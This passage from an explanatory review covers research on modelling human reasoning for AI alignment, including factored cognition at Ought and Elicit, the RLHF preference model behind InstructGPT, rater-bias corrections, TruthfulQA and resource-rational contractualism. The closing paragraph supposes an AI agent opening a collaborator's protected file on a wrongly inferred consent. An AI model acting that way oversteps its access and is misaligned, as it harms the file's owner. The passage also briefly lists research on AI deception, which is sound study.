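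Other defenders of factored cognition reply that intuition comes from many small steps, most of them forgotten. If so, enough short-term helpers could in principle retrace those steps, since Elkins's test suggests that a system of small questions can carry out any computation. But someone still has to find the right questions, and a person who has forgotten the steps behind their skill would struggle to say what they were.

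Supporters also point out that a few dozen people working for an hour can't show what millions of calls to an AI system would achieve. That is fair, but it also means the experiments on people couldn't have refuted the idea. The results are what one would expect if some reasoning can be split up only with a lot of extra work and some can barely be split up at all. They don't show which kind matters most for the decisions Ought cared about.

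### Elicit

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, at first as a tool for forecasters. It later became an assistant that finds academic papers and answers questions about them. In Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on an online forum in August 2022, the staff said that Elicit was designed to supervise reasoning processes instead of outcomes, and that it implemented factored cognition.

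Elicit separated from Ought in September 2023. Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public purpose as well as profit. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which raised $9 million. The independent directors Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt approved the sale, which they thought was the best way to raise enough money for the work.

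Elicit, which Stuhlmüller still runs, now works mostly on evidence in the life sciences. This work is close to the task in the 2023 experiments, where the program had to determine what a medical trial did and how far to trust it. The company took over Ought's mission of using progress in machine learning to help people reach good answers to hard questions. That mission doesn't require factored cognition, and a business has reason to drop the small steps wherever a single call to a stronger model gives better answers. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and said it might resume its own activities if the company returns profits to its investors.

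## Models of human reasoning in the period of language models

While Ought was breaking reasoning into steps, OpenAI was training language models on people's ratings of whole answers. Long Ouyang, who had studied with Goodman at Stanford, led the paper that made the method well known, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different skill. Given a request in French for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

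### A rating as a noisy choice

About 40 contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and ranked sets of four to nine answers that the models gave to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trained the language model to write answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model links scores to choices as follows, where r is an answer's score:

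P(rater prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the softmax rule for two options, with alpha set to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. A ranking of nine answers counts as 36 comparisons. As with Tom's utilities, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the choice probabilities, so the researchers shifted the scores to make the contractors' own answers average zero.

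The formula has no term for a rater's bias or identity. Two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If every pair of answers had the same gap in score and the raters differed only by chance, each would choose the better answer about 84% of the time. But two contractors would also agree about 73% of the time if 84% of contractors always preferred answer A and the other 16% always preferred answer B. The reward model would learn the same scores in both cases.

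A habit that most raters share is harder to notice because it doesn't look like noise. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that there is no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they partly caused such answers by telling raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. If raters pick the more hedged of two equally useful answers 70% of the time, the formula scores that answer about 0.85 points higher, and the language model learns to hedge more.

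### What the ratings showed

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. Training the largest model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

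This is strong evidence that a system can learn a lot about what people want without any theory of their mistakes. It probably worked in part because the raters had an easier job than the people in the 2016 preference study. Someone choosing between two summaries doesn't have to stick to a long plan despite temptations such as a donut store on the way. Christiano, one of Ouyang's co-authors, had predicted in 2015 that simple error models would do well enough on narrow tasks.

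The evidence is weaker on whether the ratings matched what people would want after more thought. The main test asked people much like the original raters the same kind of question, so a model that had learned their shared mistakes would do better on it. The raters hadn't written most of the requests and couldn't see how the answers would be used, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with broader human values.

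### Biased raters in 2026

The basic choice model has hardly changed. According to *From Weights to Words* (2026), the predominant approach to aligning leading AI systems is to train large models to predict human choices. The paper also describes an unsolved "inversion problem", the difficulty of separating what people intend from noise, habits, impulses and biases. Evans and Stuhlmüller took up the same problem in 2015.

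Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, write that developers still typically use the same noise parameter for every comparison. They propose lowering it wherever a second language model detects a likely bias in the choice. In an example of such a bias, psychologists describe Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, even though being both can't be more probable than being a bank teller.

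If three out of four raters choose the wrong answer to the Linda problem and everyone is given the same noise parameter, the best-fitting scores always favor the wrong answer. Lowering the parameter from 1 to 0.1 widens the gap between the scores from 1.1 points to 11, because a larger gap is needed to explain the same three-to-one split. If the parameter is 0.1 for the three suspicious choices and 0.9 for the other one, the three together count for less than the one, and the right answer gets the higher score.

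Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They labeled the biased answer as the preferred one three times out of four, then measured how often each trained model gave the unbiased answer.

| Model | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|
| Before training on the biased labels | 42.4% |
| After training with a fixed noise parameter | 1.8% |
| After training with an adjusted noise parameter | 67.6% |

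The improvement is very large, but the researchers simulated the raters, so it isn't clear how much of this bias real ratings contain. The method also depends on the second model recognizing the bias. The adjustment raised the score by more than 80 points for the 21 biases that the second model identified best, but by at most one point for the four on which it was close to guessing. These questions have agreed correct answers, but there is no such answer for the person who skips cleaning the house to go to a party. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer.

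Their method also models people in less detail than the 2016 study did. It identifies choices to ignore, whereas the 2016 program could use Beth's detour around the donut shop as evidence of what she liked.

Biechy and colleagues show why ignoring suspicious choices may not be enough. They prove that a slot-machine player with confirmation bias has some probability of staying at a worse machine forever. An assistant that learned from this player's choices would recommend the worse machine, making the player even more confident.

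### False beliefs copied from people

Language models learn a great deal of human error from the text people write, before anyone rates their answers. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguished two kinds of false answer. GPT-3 answered that 1,241 × 123 is 14,812 (it is 152,643) because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough, and a better model would make fewer mistakes like that. But when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. People often write that, so a model that predicts human text well should produce it. Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods.

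TruthfulQA has 817 questions, on 38 topics, that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it contains no false claims, so "No comment" counts. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Of the model's answers, 21% were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. The human figures come from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access.

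Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model about a sixtieth of its size. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, which suggests that the misconceptions were the problem. This comparison matters because the researchers had discarded some early questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which could have made larger models look worse.

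Christiano pointed out in 2015 that an accurate copy of a person includes the person's errors, and the benchmark applies this point to text. It doesn't model a person or explain why people hold false beliefs.

The 2021 TruthfulQA scores are now out of date, and so is the worry that models would do worse on the test as they grew, at least for models that also learn from ratings. InstructGPT already gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Evans's list of research updates includes an improved multiple-choice version of the test. In 2026, Horter and colleagues used TruthfulQA only to check that their training hadn't damaged the model's other abilities, and found a change of half a percentage point.

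In 2025, Evans listed the research topics of his group, Truthful AI, as deception, what AI systems know about their own situation, how they use facts learned only in training, and how training on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make them behave badly in general. These studies are all about AI systems, and his descriptions of them don't rely on a model of how people reason.

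### How far people think ahead

Other researchers continued to model people. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023), a paper for a 2024 machine learning conference, begins with a weakness of the softmax rule. The rule makes the chance of an action depend on how good the action is, but not on how hard its value is to work out. Suppose someone in a maze goes to the orange exit when the route is obvious, but to the blue exit when the route to the orange one is equally long and harder to find. A softmax model treats the two mazes as the same, so it can explain the change only as chance.

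Jacob and colleagues instead assume that the person searches a limited number of steps ahead and chooses the best option found so far. They call this limit the inference budget, and their program infers it along with what the person wants. Their model is close to the shortsighted planner in Evans's textbook, but it takes less computation to infer how shortsighted the person is. A search 20 steps deep includes every shallower search, so the program can consider 20 possible budgets with about as much computation as one.

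They tried the method on simulated walkers in mazes and on people playing a color game or chess. In the color game, a speaker describes one of three colors so that a listener can pick it out. If two of the three could be called purple, a speaker who thinks about the listener may say "blue" instead. The budget is the number of rounds of such reasoning in the color game and the amount of search before a move in chess. The table shows how often each model predicted the walker's next move, the speaker's color or the chess player's next move.

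| Task | Comparison model | Inference budget model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | 20% | 44% |
| Color game, players grouped by skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Color game, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The comparison model is softmax noise in the first three rows and, in the chess row, an established method that adjusts how much a player relies on first impressions rather than search.

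One model clearly outperforms the other only in the mazes, where the simulated walkers behaved exactly as that model assumed. With real people the two are nearly tied, and in the color game a model that did not reason about the other player scored 83.3%. The inferred budgets are more impressive. The program inferred that stronger chess players search more, and that people search more against stronger opponents and when they have more time. In the color game, it inferred that the weakest speakers take words literally. Nobody had built these patterns in, so the budget probably measures something real about how much people think.

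This work doesn't yet help much with finding out what people want. Neither human test involved an unknown preference, because chess players want to win and the researchers knew which color each speaker had to describe. The maze test had unknown preferences, and the program recovered the walkers' budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues suggest that its remaining errors came from the rewards it inferred.

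### Programs that language models write

A hand-written model can use only what the researcher thought to include. If a model of a tug-of-war leaves out injuries, it cannot account for the news that someone has sprained a wrist. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), including Tenenbaum, suggest that people overcome this limit by building a small mental model for each situation. The researchers imitated this by having a language model write a new probabilistic program for each question, using WebPPL, the language of Evans's textbook.

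The language model first translates the known facts and the question into fragments of code. Then it writes down background knowledge in plain English, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which facts depend on which. Finally it writes the whole program. At each stage it produces several candidates and keeps the one it scores highest. WebPPL then runs the program and works out the probabilities by Bayesian inference.

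People and programs received the same short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons, then estimated the athletes' strength and predicted who would win. One experiment added other participants' remarks about what would change their predictions, which the researchers could not have planned for. In all three experiments, the programs matched people's judgments better than the same language model did when it answered directly or reasoned in words first. Wong and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

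The approach could remove a serious obstacle to inferring preferences, since Evans and his co-authors had to write each flawed planner themselves. A language model could presumably write a program that models Alice, who set out for the vegetarian cafe and ate donuts, but someone would still have to decide that eating the donuts was the mistake.

Chandra and colleagues seek the same generality in a different way. They point out that a program about one person choosing among food trucks isn't a theory of how people understand minds, just as one circuit diagram isn't a theory of electromagnetism. They propose that the programming language itself is the theory. Their language, memo, can describe any number of people and layers of reasoning, but facts about a particular situation, such as the food trucks, have to come from elsewhere.

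Some cognitive scientists now use models of people to study AI systems. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech, in which a speaker weighs competing goals, to estimate the weights language models give to such goals. Someone asked about a friend's terrible cake, for example, may have to choose between being accurate and being kind. Ullman, who was first author on the helping and hindering study, is one of the researchers. The weights changed a lot early in reinforcement learning, and the choice of starting model and its original training text had more lasting effects than the feedback data or the training method. If that holds up, correcting the raters' biases would fix only part of the problem, because much of a model's character is there before the ratings begin.

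### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who had worked on goal inference at MIT, criticized this approach from within the same tradition. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue against the assumptions that people roughly maximize the satisfaction of their preferences and that AI systems should do the same on their behalf.

They agree with Evans that noise isn't an adequate model of human error, but they doubt that listing biases will work, as the 2016 study tried to do, because a researcher may leave out an important one. Learning the biases from data is also a problem, because Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behavior alone can't separate goals from errors. They suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and memory, an idea they take from Lieder and Griffiths. This would rule out the contrary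 smoker, who always picks what he values least, since limited thinking doesn't explain why anyone would do that. It would also give more weight to choices made after longer thought.

This assumption less obviously accounts for Fred, who smokes while wishing to quit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain some habits as a way to save the effort of planning, and smoking after dinner could be one of them. But Fred has thought about smoking for years, and a lack of time to think is not his problem during a craving.

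Their deeper objection is to treating preferences as basic. People have reasons, such as wanting to be honest or helpful, and try to work out preferences from them, sometimes without success. Someone choosing between a democracy where they may be poor and a secure country without political freedom may be unable to rank the two, and a utility function can only represent that as a tie. Promises are also hard to represent with the usual reward functions, which score each moment separately, because keeping a promise depends on what happened earlier. This makes it hard to describe the person who promised to clean the house, even before asking which of their choices was the mistake.

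Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI assistant with agreed standards for a good assistant rather than with a person's preferences. RLHF may already be closer to this than its formula suggests. OpenAI's contractors followed written instructions about what makes an answer good, so their choices partly reflected how well an answer met OpenAI's standard. But the people affected didn't agree to that standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think they should have a say.

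Tessler, at Google DeepMind, also studies how people who want different things can reach agreement. His publications there include a 2022 paper on fine-tuning language models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences and a 2023 paper on language agents that represent individuals in group decisions. This work tries to resolve disagreement, whereas InstructGPT's reward model treats disagreement among raters as noise around one shared score.

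Zhi-Xuan, Wong, Goodman and Tenenbaum are among the researchers behind a proposal for how an AI system might act on agreements that nobody has had time to make. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, say that it should approximate what the people affected would agree to if they could negotiate with full information. Working that out is expensive, so the system should choose among cheaper methods, such as following a rule or simulating the negotiation, by maximizing:

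expected product of everyone's gains − cost of the method

Multiplying two people's gains favors balanced deals, since gains of 5 and 5 give a product of 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give only 9. Suppose following the usual rule leads to a product of 20, minus 1 for the effort, and simulating a negotiation leads to 25, minus 8. The system should follow the rule, because 19 is more than 17. If the simulation would find a deal worth 60, the system should simulate the negotiation instead.

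The researchers tested this on four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one kind, the agent could open a protected file belonging to an unreachable collaborator. In half of the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to apply rules wrote little and did badly on those cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most, and models that first decided which method to use fell in between. The smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini, seemed to gain most from being able to choose its method.

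These results show that prompts can make a model put more effort into unusual cases. They provide little evidence about whether simulated negotiation gives good answers, because the researchers wrote the cases and defined the correct answers as what such a negotiation would produce. The simulation also depends on what each person wants, which the language model infers from its general knowledge, with no explicit model of the person to check. If the language model wrongly infers that the absent collaborator wouldn't mind, it will open the file even though the collaborator had no part in the agreement.
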